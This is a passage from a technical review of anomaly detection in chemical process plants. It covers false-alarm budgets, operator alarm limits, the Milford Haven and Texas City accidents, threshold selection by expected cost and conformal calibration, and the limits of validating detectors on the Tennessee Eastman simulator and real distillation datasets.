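*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) calculates that a detector deciding every 10 seconds would raise roughly one false alarm every three hours. The Tennessee Eastman data that Hartung and colleagues used for their 2023 comparison has a three-minute interval. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate on that benchmark would raise about 5 false alarms a day, and one with the same rate on 30-second plant data would raise 29. However, deciding less often delays alarms.

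The control room can instead start from an alarm budget, agreeing on a number of false alarms per day before anyone tests the detector. Dividing that number by the decisions per day gives the permitted false-alarm rate. With a decision every 30 seconds, a budget of one false alarm a day permits a rate of 0.035%, and one a week permits 0.005%. Blakely, who fixed the budget in advance, chose 0.1%. All the detectors on one operator's screens have to share the budget, and twenty columns with a 0.1% detector each would produce 58 false alarms a day. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) notes that measures such as AUROC, which rate how well a detector ranks readings, cannot specify the alarm rate of a deployed system.

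Faults are also rare, so a low false-positive rate can still produce more false flags than true ones. Suppose the column has one fault every 30 days, the fault lasts an hour, and the detector flags 80% of the readings during it. Thirty days contain 86,400 readings, 120 of them during the fault and 86,280 normal. The detector correctly flags 96. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags 86 normal readings, so about 53% of the flagged readings come from the fault. At 1%, it flags 863 normal readings, and only about 10% of the flagged readings do.

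Flagging all 120 faulty readings would raise the share of flagged readings that are real faults only from 53% to 58%, or from 10% to 12%. Raising that share to 90% would take a false-positive rate of about 0.012%. Test data can make the problem hard to see because they often contain a far higher share of anomalies than plant data. For example, 15% of UTOPYA's test windows are anomalous, so if a detector flags 80% of the anomalous windows and 1% of the normal ones, 93% of the windows it flags are anomalous.

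Counting readings instead of alarms also makes the detector look better. All 96 correct flags fall within one hour, so they are one event for the operator, but the 86 false flags can fall anywhere in the month. If each false flag starts its own alarm, the operator answers 87 alarms to find one fault. False flags tend to cluster, which lowers the number. With four readings to a cluster, there would be about 22 false alarms for each real one at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and about 216 at 1%.

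### How many alarms an operator can handle

Limits on alarm load come from EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, and from the American standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart IEC 62682. EEMUA (2024) has since issued a fourth edition of its guide. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the limits from the earlier editions, all of them for one operator's console:

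| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| New alarms per ten minutes, steady operation | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes, during an upset | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | below 1% | above 2.5% |
| Stale alarms (active for about a day or longer) | fewer than 5 (ISA, IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | more than 20 |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. The steady limit is based on the assumption that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act, and see the process turn around, so one alarm every ten minutes would keep an operator fully occupied. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, these documents give 12 alarms an hour as the highest manageable rate over the long term.

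An operator who can handle one alarm every ten minutes can handle 144 a day, so 3 false alarms a day take up 2% of that capacity and 29 take up 20%. These percentages probably understate the burden, because an operator may have to compare trends for half an hour to establish that an anomaly score is a false alarm.

Many control rooms have no capacity for more alarms. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) reports a study of 37 consoles in refining and petrochemicals. About a third met the limit of one alarm per ten minutes, about a quarter had one to two, and about two in five had more. The data are two decades old, but Chemical Engineering describes rates of thousands of alarms a day as common in the chemical industries. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that investigators from the oil company Esso, investigating an incident, counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour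 shift, or about 12 a minute.

Operators cope with such rates by responding to fewer alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that a poor alarm rate in steady operation leads operators to doubt alarms and habitually ignore them. Operators who have not yet started ignoring alarms can also miss faults. Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, cite a 1984 observation that operators tend to acknowledge oscillating alarms before working out their cause, so a dangerous condition can develop after the alarm has been acknowledged. A learned detector can easily produce oscillating alarms, because a score that hovers near the threshold crosses it repeatedly. Accident investigations and expert guidance establish that operators stop responding, but they don't provide a way to calculate how many alarms operators would neglect in a control room with 29 false ones a day.

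The explosions and fire at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 are the usual example of alarm overload. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, published by the UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a barrage of alarms throughout the five hours before the accident. HSE's investigation report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. The control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut, and the displays gave no overview of the process. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. A 2007 report by the US Chemical Safety Board adds that the control system did not calculate a mass balance and that the operators did not know how to do so themselves.

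A multivariate detector can catch a contradiction such as a valve that reads open while nothing flows through it. But five hours into an upset, nearly every reading is abnormal. The detector would have been correctly in alarm the whole time, giving operators one more alarm to acknowledge. To be useful, it would have needed a display that picked out the valve from the other abnormal readings.

Under HSE's principles for alarms, every alarm should have a defined response. Many anomaly detectors would fail this requirement because they report only that something is unusual. A plant can instead send the detector's warnings to a list that an engineer reviews once a shift, which keeps them out of the operator's alarm load. This is good enough for a condenser that fouls over weeks, but too slow for a fault that becomes dangerous within the hour.

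### Missed and late detection

A detection is early enough only if three times fit within the process safety time, which runs from the start of the fault to the hazardous event:

detection delay + operator's response time + time for the action to take effect < process safety time

Suppose a loss of reflux would bring the column to a dangerous pressure in 60 minutes. Under Bridges's rule, the operator gets at most half of that, 30 minutes. If the pressure takes 10 minutes to come down after the operator cuts the steam, the detector has 20 minutes to raise an alarm. An alarm after 45 minutes would count as a success in a table of detected fault episodes, but it would come too late to prevent the dangerous pressure.

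The share of a fault's readings that a detector flags can mislead because it doesn't show when the alarm comes. A detector that flags 80% of the readings in a one-hour fault misses 12 minutes of them. The alarm comes almost at once if the missed readings are scattered, but 12 minutes late if they are the first ones. That delay is acceptable when the process safety time is 60 minutes, but leaves too little time to respond when it is 15. A useful test therefore counts a fault as caught only if the alarm arrives before a deadline, which must be based on the process.

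The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 was a case with ample time and no detection. It killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the CSB's report, operators were starting up the raffinate splitter, a distillation column 52 metres tall. Its level transmitter covered a span of only 1.5 metres near the bottom. During the night, operators had filled the column past the top of that span. The day operator restarted the feed at 9:51 a.m. and kept the outlet valve at the bottom closed after a misunderstanding about which product should go to storage. From then on the transmitter's reading fell while the liquid rose:

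| Time | Transmitter reading (% of span) | Level the reading implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The transmitter was out of calibration. It was also completely submerged, so its reading depended on the density of the liquid, which was falling as the liquid heated up.

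The other level safeguards failed as well. A high-level alarm tied to the same transmitter had sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion. Operators expected this because they routinely overfilled the column during start-ups. A separate backup switch, set a little higher, never sounded, and the operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. The glass gauge on the side of the column had been too dirty to read for years.

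The flow readings were inconsistent with the transmitter's level reading. At 10:10 a.m., 20,000 barrels a day of liquid were entering the column. The outflow meter showed 4,100, although the valve was shut and the CSB concluded that probably nothing was leaving. Even if the outflow reading had been right, the column would have been gaining about 660 barrels an hour, yet its indicated level was falling. Either at least one instrument was wrong or the liquid was going somewhere else. The operator had reason to think it was going somewhere else, since at past start-ups the level had dropped as liquid filled the pipes and heat exchangers. Nobody had told the operator that the night shift had already filled them. The control system showed inflow and outflow on separate screens and calculated no mass balance, and the start-up procedure did not require one.

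A learned detector might not have caught this. One trained on steady operation would probably have sounded an alarm from the first minute of the start-up, as at every earlier one, and operators would have treated it like the 3:09 alarm. One trained on past start-ups would have learned from poor examples. The CSB examined 19 start-ups from the previous five years and found that most had deviated from the written procedure. Operators usually kept the level far above the specified 50%, so a reading near the top of the span was normal in the data. A mass balance needs no examples and would have worked the same way at any start-up. Detection is especially important during start-ups. A 1996 analysis of 15 years of operations by Amoco, which had owned the refinery before BP, found incidents ten times more likely during start-ups than in normal operation.

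Texas City also shows how the right response can change with time. The process safety time was long, with about 3 hours and 20 minutes between the restart and the moment liquid spilled over the top, at 1:14 p.m. Opening the outlet at 10:10 would have solved the problem. The operator did open it later, and liquid began to leave at 12:59. But the hot outflow passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, which rapidly heated the upper part of the column. The contents expanded, and the level kept rising although the total amount of liquid had begun to fall. The first relief valve opened at 1:13:56, and the explosion followed about six minutes later. An operator who had learned at 12:59 only that something was wrong with the level could not have known that opening the outlet now carried its own risk.

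### Choosing a threshold by expected cost

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more faults and raises more false alarms, so the best setting depends on what each costs. Over a month,

expected cost = (false alarms × cost of one) + (faults × share missed × cost of a missed fault)

Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the cost avoided by catching more faults exceeds the cost of the extra false alarms. Hartung and colleagues state that a missed anomaly generally costs more than a false alarm, but that the costs must be defined case by case. They recommend AUPRC for comparing detectors when those costs are unknown. AUPRC is reasonable for choosing between algorithms, but a plant still has to pick one threshold.

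In an invented example, a plant has one fault a month and each false alarm costs 200 euros, roughly the cost of the staff time spent checking it. Changing the detector's threshold to raise the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% increases false alarms from 2.88 to 28.8 a day and the share of faults caught from 60% to 90%.

| Per 30 days | No detector | Threshold at 0.1% | Threshold at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
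| False alarms | 0 | 86 | 864 |
| Cost of false alarms | 0 € | 17,280 € | 172,800 € |
| Total if a missed fault costs 100,000 € | 100,000 € | 57,280 € | 182,800 € |
| Total if a missed fault costs 1,000,000 € | 1,000,000 € | 417,280 € | 272,800 € |

The lower threshold costs 155,520 euros more a month in false alarms and catches 0.3 more faults, so it pays only if a missed fault costs more than about 518,000 euros (155,520 / 0.3). If a missed fault costs 100,000 euros, the detector that catches 90% of faults is worse than no detector. The break-even cost rises as faults become rarer. With one fault a year, it is twelve times higher, above 6 million euros.

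These numbers assume that operators check every alarm. Suppose they check all of them when there are 3 a day but only four in five when there are 29. The share of faults caught at the lower threshold then falls from 90% to 72%, and the break-even cost rises to about 1 million euros. If they check only two in three, the share caught is 60%, the same as at the higher threshold but with far more false alarms. If they check fewer than that, the lower threshold is worse no matter how much a missed fault costs. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that real alarms are no more likely to be checked than false ones, although a persistent fault keeps raising the alarm. Still, the gain from a lower threshold can disappear if operators check fewer alarms, and tests on recorded data would not reveal that change.

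Another layer of protection can lower the average cost of a miss. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* gives a risk reduction factor of up to ten for an ordinary alarm with an operator's response. If such an alarm stops nine out of ten of the faults that the detector misses, at no cost, only one miss in ten becomes an accident. The accident would then have to cost about 5.2 million euros to justify the lower threshold. If stopping each of the nine faults requires a shutdown that costs 100,000 euros, the figure is about 4.3 million. Both figures assume that the alarm works and has its own instrument. At Texas City, one level alarm shared the faulty transmitter, and the other was broken.

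The costs of false alarms and misses also depend on what happens after the detector's decision. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) compares two arrangements on a production line. Where rejected items are scrapped and accepted ones are inspected further, avoiding false alarms matters more, because they cause direct waste while the inspection can still catch missed defects. Where accepted items leave the factory unchecked, avoiding misses matters more. In a chemical plant, an operator checks the detector's alarms, and trips can still act on faults it misses. Taking the operator out would make false alarms much more expensive. If the detector cut the steam itself and each needless cut cost 5,000 euros, the 86 false alarms a month at the 0.1% setting would cost about 430,000 euros.

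Money is a poor measure of the harm from an accident like Texas City, and safety engineers mostly work with a tolerable frequency of fatal accidents instead. The expected-cost rule suits faults that spoil product or damage equipment. Those are also the faults a learned detector is most likely to find in time.

### Persistence filters

A persistence filter, the previous section's rule of waiting for several high readings in a row, is the easiest way to cut false alarms, but it works less well when flags cluster. Suppose a detector scores the column every 30 seconds, flags 1% of normal readings and raises an alarm after three flags in a row. If the flags were independent, it would raise about one false alarm a year. If instead each flag has a 75% chance of being followed by another, the 28.8 flags a day form about 7 runs, and more than half of these last at least three readings, which produces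 about 4 false alarms a day.

A longer filter that requires ten flags in a row would cut false alarms to about one every two days. But it would usually delay real alarms by more than ten readings, because detectors do not flag every reading during a fault. If the detector flags each faulty reading with a probability of 80%, independently, three flags in a row take 2.4 minutes on average and ten take 21. An alarm on any eight of the last ten readings would sound within five minutes about two-thirds of the time, but it would let through more clusters of false flags.

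Filters and deadbands also prevent chattering, in which an alarm repeatedly switches on and off. The IChemE Safety Centre attributes chattering to hardware faults or to missing delays and deadbands. With a deadband, an alarm that starts when the score passes 10 might not clear until the score drops below 9.

### Conformal thresholds

A conformal threshold sets the false-alarm rate directly. Engineers train the detector on one part of the normal record and then score n further normal readings that it has not seen, the calibration set. For each new reading they compute a p-value:

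p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm if p is no higher than the chosen rate α. If the new reading is normal and comes from the same source as the calibration readings, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the chance that it ranks in the top 0.1% is at most 0.1%. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that this guarantee is largely independent of the model that produces the scores, so it applies to an autoencoder as well as to PCA. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes plotting the p-values on a chart with a red line at α, so that operators need to learn only one rule.

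The calibration set has to be large enough for p-values to reach α. With 500 readings, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.2%, so a detector with α at 0.1% could never raise an alarm and would need at least 999 readings. To limit false alarms to one a week at 30-second intervals, a detector needs about 20,000 calibration readings, a full week of normal operation, and the threshold is then the highest score of that week.

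The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible calibration sets, and a plant has just one. With 999 readings and α at 0.1%, there is about a one-in-seven chance that the threshold's true false-positive rate is more than double the target. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* uses a stricter alternative, a tolerance limit, which sets the threshold so that the true rate stays below the target with a stated confidence. If the threshold is the highest calibration score, 95% confidence at a 0.1% target requires 2,995 readings (only 25 hours of data) instead of 999.

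The conformal argument requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the readings would not change their statistics, but successive readings from a column are too similar to meet this condition. If scores stay similar for about ten minutes, a day provides roughly 144 effectively independent scores, and collecting 2,995 takes about three weeks. A detector can also meet a 0.1% false-alarm rate over a month and still raise all 86 false alarms on four hot afternoons.

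Plant conditions also drift, so a threshold calibrated in March may be too low in July, when warmer cooling water pushes many normal scores above it. Pedestrian counts drift too, and *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) reviews the theory for such data. Some results bound how far the actual false-alarm rate can stray from the target when the data are not exchangeable. Others show that the standard method still works for many kinds of dependent data, with a somewhat weaker guarantee. Neither kind of result keeps a threshold accurate after a change that the calibration period did not contain.

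One answer to drift is a threshold that adjusts itself. After each reading,

new threshold = old threshold + η × (a − α)

where a is 1 if the detector raised an alarm and 0 if it did not, and η sets the speed. Each alarm pushes the threshold up a lot and each quiet reading lets it down a little. Adding up all the steps over T readings shows that the average alarm rate differs from α by exactly the total change in the threshold divided by ηT. As long as the threshold stays within some range, this difference shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the data do.

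That guarantee also holds during faults, which is a serious defect in a fault detector. Suppose α is 0.1%, η is 0.1 and a fouling condenser raises the score by 0.0001 at each reading, or about 0.3 a day. The threshold rises with the score and needs an alarm rate of only 0.2% to keep pace, so the operator sees about 6 alarms a day instead of 3 for as long as the fouling continues. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) argues that some loss of this kind is unavoidable for any monitor that adapts to the plant while keeping to a fixed alarm tolerance.

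Refreshing the calibration set with recent data, another common remedy, has a similar weakness. Once readings from a developing fault enter the set, they make later faulty readings look ordinary, which delays detection. *The Price of Self-Calibration* cites work that removes this contamination by testing against a fixed reference from before the change. But a fixed reference doesn't adjust when the cooling water warms in July. An automatic rule can hardly tell this warming from a slowly fouling condenser using the scores alone, so someone who knows the plant has to decide which recent readings count as normal.

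## Validation on simulated plants

Before a control room can rely on a detector, someone has to measure how often it raises false alarms and how many faults it finds. Both measurements need records of when each fault began, which companies rarely publish. Hartung and colleagues (2026) cite a review that found only 12% of the methods it covered had been applied to real industrial data. Werner, Arweiler and colleagues (2026) write in *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* that, until recently, the only openly available data on a chemical process came from a simulator, the Tennessee Eastman process.

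### The Tennessee Eastman process

James Downs and Ernest Vogel, engineers at the Tennessee Eastman Company, presented the problem at a 1990 meeting and published it in 1993. Downs and Vogel (1993), in *A plant-wide industrial process control problem*, describe a model of an industrial process for developing and comparing methods of process control. They based it on an existing plant and identify its eight chemicals only by the letters A to H. Gases A, C, D and E enter a reactor, where two reactions that release heat produce the liquid products G and H:

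A + C + D → G

A + C + E → H

Side reactions produce an unwanted liquid, F. A condenser cools the stream leaving the reactor, a separator divides it into gas and liquid, and a compressor returns the unreacted gas to the reactor. A small purge stream keeps B, an inert gas that enters with the feed, from building up in this loop. The liquid flows to a stripper, a column similar to a distillation column, which removes the remaining reactants and delivers G and H at its base. Because the gas circulates, a disturbance in one unit soon reaches the others, so the process is a sensible test for detectors that use many sensors together.

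The model has 12 manipulated variables and 41 measurements, of which 22 are continuous readings such as flows, pressures and temperatures, and 19 are compositions. Most data files omit one manipulated variable, leaving 52 columns of process data with a reading every three minutes. The data depend on the controllers added to the model, which vary between researchers. McAvoy and Ye, in *Base control for the Tennessee Eastman problem*, begin with eight flow loops and two temperature loops.

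The original problem defines 20 disturbances, which researchers use as faults. Seven are sudden step changes, such as the loss of the A feed or a jump in cooling water temperature. Five are random variations in feed composition or in feed and cooling water temperatures, one is a slow drift in the reaction rates, and two are sticking cooling water valves. The problem statement does not give the causes of the other five.

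Control engineers adopted the process first. Downs and Skogestad recall that its purpose was to let researchers compare rival approaches, and they add that, almost 20 years later, much of the research on plant-wide control had still had little influence in industry. Fault detection researchers also needed a common test. Hartung and colleagues attribute the process's lasting popularity to its realistic plant layout, random disturbances and free access.

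The older data files contain one test run per fault. *Tennessee Eastman Process data set* describes each as a 48-hour run in which the fault begins at hour 8, so the first 160 of the 960 readings are normal. A single run gives little evidence of how reliably a detector finds a fault. In 2017, Rieth, Amsel and colleagues released *Additional Tennessee Eastman Process Simulation Data for Anomaly Detection Evaluation*, which contains 500 runs for each fault and 500 fault-free runs, each with different random numbers. According to *TEP Fault Detection*, the test runs still last 48 hours, with faults starting at hour 8.

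### The 2023 comparison of neural detectors

Hartung and colleagues used this larger data set for their 2023 comparison of 27 neural detectors. They trained each detector on fault-free runs and divided the test data into five parts. They tuned the detector's settings on one part, measured its performance on the parts not directly next to it, and averaged the results over all five choices of tuning part. Each method had 24 hours of computing time for training and evaluation. One of the 27 was an untrained LSTM autoencoder, included as a control.

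| Detector | Family | F1 score | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeatGAN | Generative | 0.9699 | 0.9896 |
| LSTM-P | Forecasting | 0.9693 | 0.9824 |
| TCN-S2S-AE | Reconstruction | 0.9632 | 0.9914 |
| Untrained LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction | 0.9333 | 0.9792 |
| THOC (lowest F1 score) | Hybrid | 0.9074 | 0.9618 |

In the published version, the reconstruction methods have the highest mean F1 score (0.941), followed by the generative methods (0.938) and the forecasting methods (0.928), so the families barely differ.

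The untrained network came eleventh of the 27 on the combined ranking. Its weights are random, so its output has little to do with its input. When the readings are standardised, its reconstruction error is probably close to the sum of their squared distances from their normal averages. That score does not reflect the relations between sensors, which are the main reason for using a learned detector. The network's AUPRC of 0.979 therefore suggests that most of the simulated faults push individual readings far from their averages.

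### What an F1 score of 0.9333 means

Eight of the 27 methods, including the untrained network, had an F1 score of exactly 0.9333, and four others scored between 0.9334 and 0.9337. Eight methods would be unlikely to agree to four decimal places if each were detecting faults in its own way, so most likely all eight flagged practically every reading.

Let p be the share of test readings that are anomalous. A detector that flags everything finds all the anomalies, so its recall is 1, and its precision is p. Its F1 score is then

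F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

which equals 0.9333 when p = 0.875, or seven anomalous readings for every normal one.

A network that has learned something useful can also end up with the flag-everything score, because the comparison reports each method's best F1 score. A detector that raises no false alarms and flags a share r of the anomalous readings scores 2r / (1 + r), so with p at 0.875 it beats flagging everything only if r is above 87.5%. Suppose a detector separates 80% of the anomalous readings cleanly and cannot tell the rest from normal ones. Flagging only the 80% gives an F1 score of 0.889. Lowering the threshold until it flags everything raises the score to 0.9333, although the detector is then permanently in alarm. Its AUPRC would be about 0.986, because AUPRC also reflects the correct ranking of the 80%. This would explain how the eight tied methods could have AUPRCs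 ranging from 0.962 to 0.981. The choice of faults makes this outcome more likely, since faults 3, 9 and 15 are known to be hard to detect. A detector that flagged every reading of the other 17 faults and nothing else would have an F1 score of only 0.919.

Hartung and colleagues do not state the anomalous share of their test data, and the known formats do not give 0.875:

| Data | Anomalous share p | F1 score for flagging everything |
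|---|---|---|
| Faulty test runs, anomalous from hour 8 | 0.833 | 0.909 |
| The same runs plus the fault-free runs | 0.794 | 0.885 |
| Faulty runs labelled anomalous throughout, plus the fault-free runs | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Share that would explain the tie | 0.875 | 0.933 |

The third row is plausible. Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in the *Supporting Information* for *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, plot the pressure during one faulty run and note that the "entire run is considered faulty", although the pressure does not move until about reading 170. Preparing the data can also change the share of faulty readings, because a detector that needs a window of past readings cannot score the normal readings at the start of a run. If each faulty run lost its first 46 readings, flagging everything would score 0.9335. That is close to 0.9333, but no whole number of lost readings gives exactly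 that score.

Eight methods also scored below 0.9333. If each method's threshold had been chosen to suit the readings it was scored on, none could have done worse than flagging everything. Thresholds carried over from the tuning part, or differences in how the methods window the data, could produce lower scores. The flag-everything explanation therefore remains an inference. Even if it is wrong, any test set with so many anomalies gives a high F1 score to a useless detector. By contrast, in the previous section's example of a column with a one-hour fault every 30 days, p is 0.0014, and flagging everything would score only 0.003.

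The winning score is also a poor guide to the alarms an operator would see. With p at 0.875, an F1 score of 0.97 is compatible with any false-positive rate from 0 to 43%. With a decision every three minutes, a 43% rate would mean about 200 false alarms a day.

The score is almost as uninformative about delay. Each fault lasts 40 hours, so a detector that responds two hours late misses only 5% of the anomalous readings. If it then flagged every reading until the end and raised no false alarms, its F1 score would be 0.974, the highest in the comparison. Two hours is six times the 20 minutes available in the earlier example of lost reflux. *TimeSeAD* (Wagner, Michels and colleagues, 2023) makes the same criticism of all scores computed reading by reading. It also examines four widely used data sets from other fields and suggests that even 10% anomalous readings may be too many.

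In their 2026 study, Hartung and colleagues used the simulator again to test 30 methods, this time with a version of the F1 score that measures how well flagged periods overlap with the faults. The ranking changed considerably. An LSTM variational autoencoder rose from eleventh place on F1 score to first, while a simple autoencoder fell from fourth to fifteenth. The study also added classical methods, and PCA scored 0.863, behind 18 of the 26 neural detectors. The best score fell from 0.970 to 0.911, but the drop can't be attributed to the new metric alone because the tuning procedure also changed.

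### What makes the benchmark easy

Hartung and colleagues now give several reasons to be cautious about results on the simulator, and the same methods score far lower on data from a real distillation column.

Once a simulated fault starts, it lasts until the end of the run. Hartung and colleagues describe the faults as step changes, which fits only some of the 20, but the drifting and randomly varying ones also last to the end. A detector therefore has 800 chances to notice each fault, whereas a partly blocked line in a real plant may clear itself within the hour.

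The standard data also contain only one operating point, with no changes in product or load, so they do not test whether a detector raises false alarms during such legitimate changes. A low false-positive rate on these data shows only that the detector tolerates small fluctuations around one steady state.

Sensor noise is about 0.1% in the simulator and 0.5% to 2% in the pilot plant that Hartung and colleagues used for comparison. A fault that shifts a reading by 0.5% moves it five standard deviations at the simulator's noise level, so a simple limit would catch it. At a noise level of 1%, the same shift is half a standard deviation, and a detector has to average many readings or combine several sensors to detect it.

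The simulated control system is simple too and has no model predictive control. In their comparison with the pilot plant, Hartung and colleagues describe the simulator as often running without feedback control. In their supplement, however, they describe the fluctuations of a fault-free run as typical of feedback control, and the standard data include the measurements McAvoy and Ye feed into their loops. Fault size is probably the more important difference. In the faulty run plotted in the supplement, the pressure drops sharply, overshoots, oscillates and settles at a new level, so the controllers did not hide this fault as they would hide slow scaling in a reboiler.

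Finally, researchers tune their detectors on the same faults they test them on. The 2023 comparison used separate data for tuning and evaluation, but all of it came from the same simulator and the same list of faults. A plant that installs a detector has no labelled examples of its next fault to tune on. Papers have also used the same 20 faults for three decades, so designers may have adapted their methods to those faults without formal tuning.

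### The extended simulator

Newer versions of the simulator address some of these objections. Bathelt, Ricker and Jelali revised the code because modern simulation software no longer executed it in the order Downs and Vogel had intended, which made runs hard to repeat. They also added faults and variables. *An extended Tennessee Eastman simulation dataset for fault-detection and decision support systems* (Reinartz, Kulahci and Ravn, 2021) presents data from an extended simulator, with 28 faults at different magnitudes in six operating modes and fault-free runs in which the setpoints change or the plant moves from one mode to another.

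The fault-free changes may be the most useful addition, because a detector that raises an alarm at every change of mode would fail in a plant that makes several products. The different fault magnitudes also let a researcher find the smallest fault that a detector can catch, which matters more for early warning than its average performance on large faults.

Persistent faults still inflate scores in the version described in *Fault diagnosis*, from the software library ICE. Each run lasts 100 hours and the fault begins after 30, so 70% of the data is anomalous and a detector that flags everything gets an F1 score of 0.824. ICE uses 2,800 of these runs and trains on 80% of them, including the faulty data, which few plants could do.

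### What simulation is still good for

Werner and colleagues consider deliberate faults in industrial plants generally unacceptable for safety, regulatory and economic reasons, and Hartung and colleagues note that severe equipment failures and cascading faults are difficult or unsafe to reproduce even in a pilot plant. Simulators can reproduce such faults safely and as often as needed, for example by running a total loss of cooling water 500 times.

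Simulation also provides enough data to measure very low false-alarm rates. The 500 fault-free test runs of Rieth and colleagues add up to 1,000 days of operation, or 480,000 readings. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about 480 of them, which is enough for a precise estimate. The simulated plant doesn't age, and its cooling water doesn't warm in summer, so the measured rate is best treated as a lower limit on the rate in a real plant. A detector that exceeds its alarm budget in simulation will probably exceed it in a real plant too.

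The simulator also records exactly when each fault starts, so researchers can measure the detection delay and compare it with a process safety time. Accuracy on the standard runs alone cannot show why a detector fails. To find out, researchers can change one thing at a time, for instance by doubling the noise or retuning a controller while keeping the fault the same.

### Pairing simulated and real distillation runs

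Having the same run in both simulated and real form makes it easier to judge how far a simulated result carries over to a real plant. Werner and colleagues built such pairs for batch distillation by simulating 115 of 119 experiments on the laboratory column of Arweiler and colleagues, a glass column 1.5 metres high above a two-litre vessel. They left out the other four because the liquid separated into two layers, which their model does not cover.

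The model represents the column as 12 stages. On each stage it balances mass and energy and assumes liquid and vapour are in equilibrium. Werner and colleagues calibrated it on a single fault-free run, mainly by adjusting how much heat the glass and packing store. They kept these values fixed and simulated the other runs, taking the starting mixture, heating, pressure and average reflux ratio of each from the experimental records. The simulation matched a fault-free run with about a third of the heating power about as well as it matched the calibration run, although it deviated from some measurements in both.

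To simulate an anomaly, they changed the corresponding input at the time when the experimenters had changed it, and changed it back when the experimenters did. The results varied with the type of fault:

| Disturbance | Agreement with the experiment |
|---|---|
| Heating power raised, then lowered | Flows match in shape and size |
| Reflux ratio changed twice | Flows recover correctly, but the simulated response is too small |
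| Pressure raised temporarily | Direction is right, but the temperatures deviate noticeably |

The pressure case was the worst because the model has no pressure controller. Leaving out controllers is risky when simulating faults in a continuous column, where their reactions may be the only visible sign of a fault. In the reflux case, the first change did not appear in the measured temperatures along the column, which Werner and colleagues attribute to liquid trickling unevenly down the packing at low load. The simulation also predicted a brief change in composition that the real samples were too infrequent to show. A detector trained on the simulated values could learn to rely on signals that the real instruments don't deliver.

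The method covers 36 of the 71 confirmed anomalies in the experiments. It omits foaming and noisy or drifting sensors because none of these corresponds to an input of the model. A researcher could add drift to a simulated thermometer reading afterwards, but the simulation would not include a temperature controller's response to that drift.

The model cannot represent the anomalies in 43 experiments, so Werner and colleagues simulated those runs as they would have gone without the fault. The difference between measurement and simulation roughly shows the fault's effect, but it also includes the model's errors. The simulations provide quantities that nobody measured, such as the composition on every stage.

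Werner and colleagues have not yet trained a detector on the pairs. They propose using the pairs to train a program to turn simulated runs into realistic ones, with noise and sensor errors, a technique known as style transfer. That would allow large training sets that include dangerous faults. The program could learn what sensor noise looks like from any of the 115 pairs, but none of them includes a foaming column, so a realistic-looking simulation of foaming would still need a physical model of the foam.

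## Validation on real plants

A detector that scores well on a simulator may not work on real equipment, and until recently researchers outside the chemical companies could hardly check whether it did. In 2025 a German research project released data from two university distillation plants, and its industrial partner, BASF, added data from one of its own processes. In 2026 the project ran 30 detectors on part of these data.

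### The public data sets

The batch data come from the laboratory column described in earlier sections. Arweiler and colleagues ran 119 experiments of one to eight hours and recorded 18 sensors and 13 actuators every second. They caused faults by changing the setting of a heater, pump or valve, by adding noise or drift to a sensor's signal, or by adding or removing a substance such as a foaming agent. In most runs, each disturbance lasted 2 to 20 minutes, and the column then took from a few seconds to half an hour to recover. Most experiments with a fault have a matching fault-free experiment at the same settings for comparison.

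The experimenters knew exactly when they had introduced and removed each fault, but one of them had to judge from the recordings when its effects became visible. In one record they raised the pressure setpoint from 500 to 700 mbar, and the effect showed 26 seconds later. Whether this change counts as an anomaly depends partly on why it was made. If an operator raised the setpoint for a new product, the record would look almost the same, but an alarm would be false. Arweiler and colleagues also tried the neural detectors that had done well on the simulator and report "only very poor results", but give no figures.

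The continuous data are the closer match to a production column. Muraleedharan, Ferre and colleagues, in *Experimental time series data with and without anomalies*, describe a mini-plant with two columns. It can process about 5 tonnes a year, or little more than half a kilogram an hour. They ran three systems:

- Water alone, in one column. Nothing separates, so these runs mainly test flows, levels and pressure. Water is safe enough for unattended nights, and this is by far the longest record.
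- Butanol and water, in both columns. The vapour condenses into two liquid layers, and a settling vessel returns the watery layer to one column and the butanol-rich layer to the other, so a fault in one column can reach the other.
- A fuel additive known as OME, in one column. Chemical reactions continue inside the column while it separates the products.

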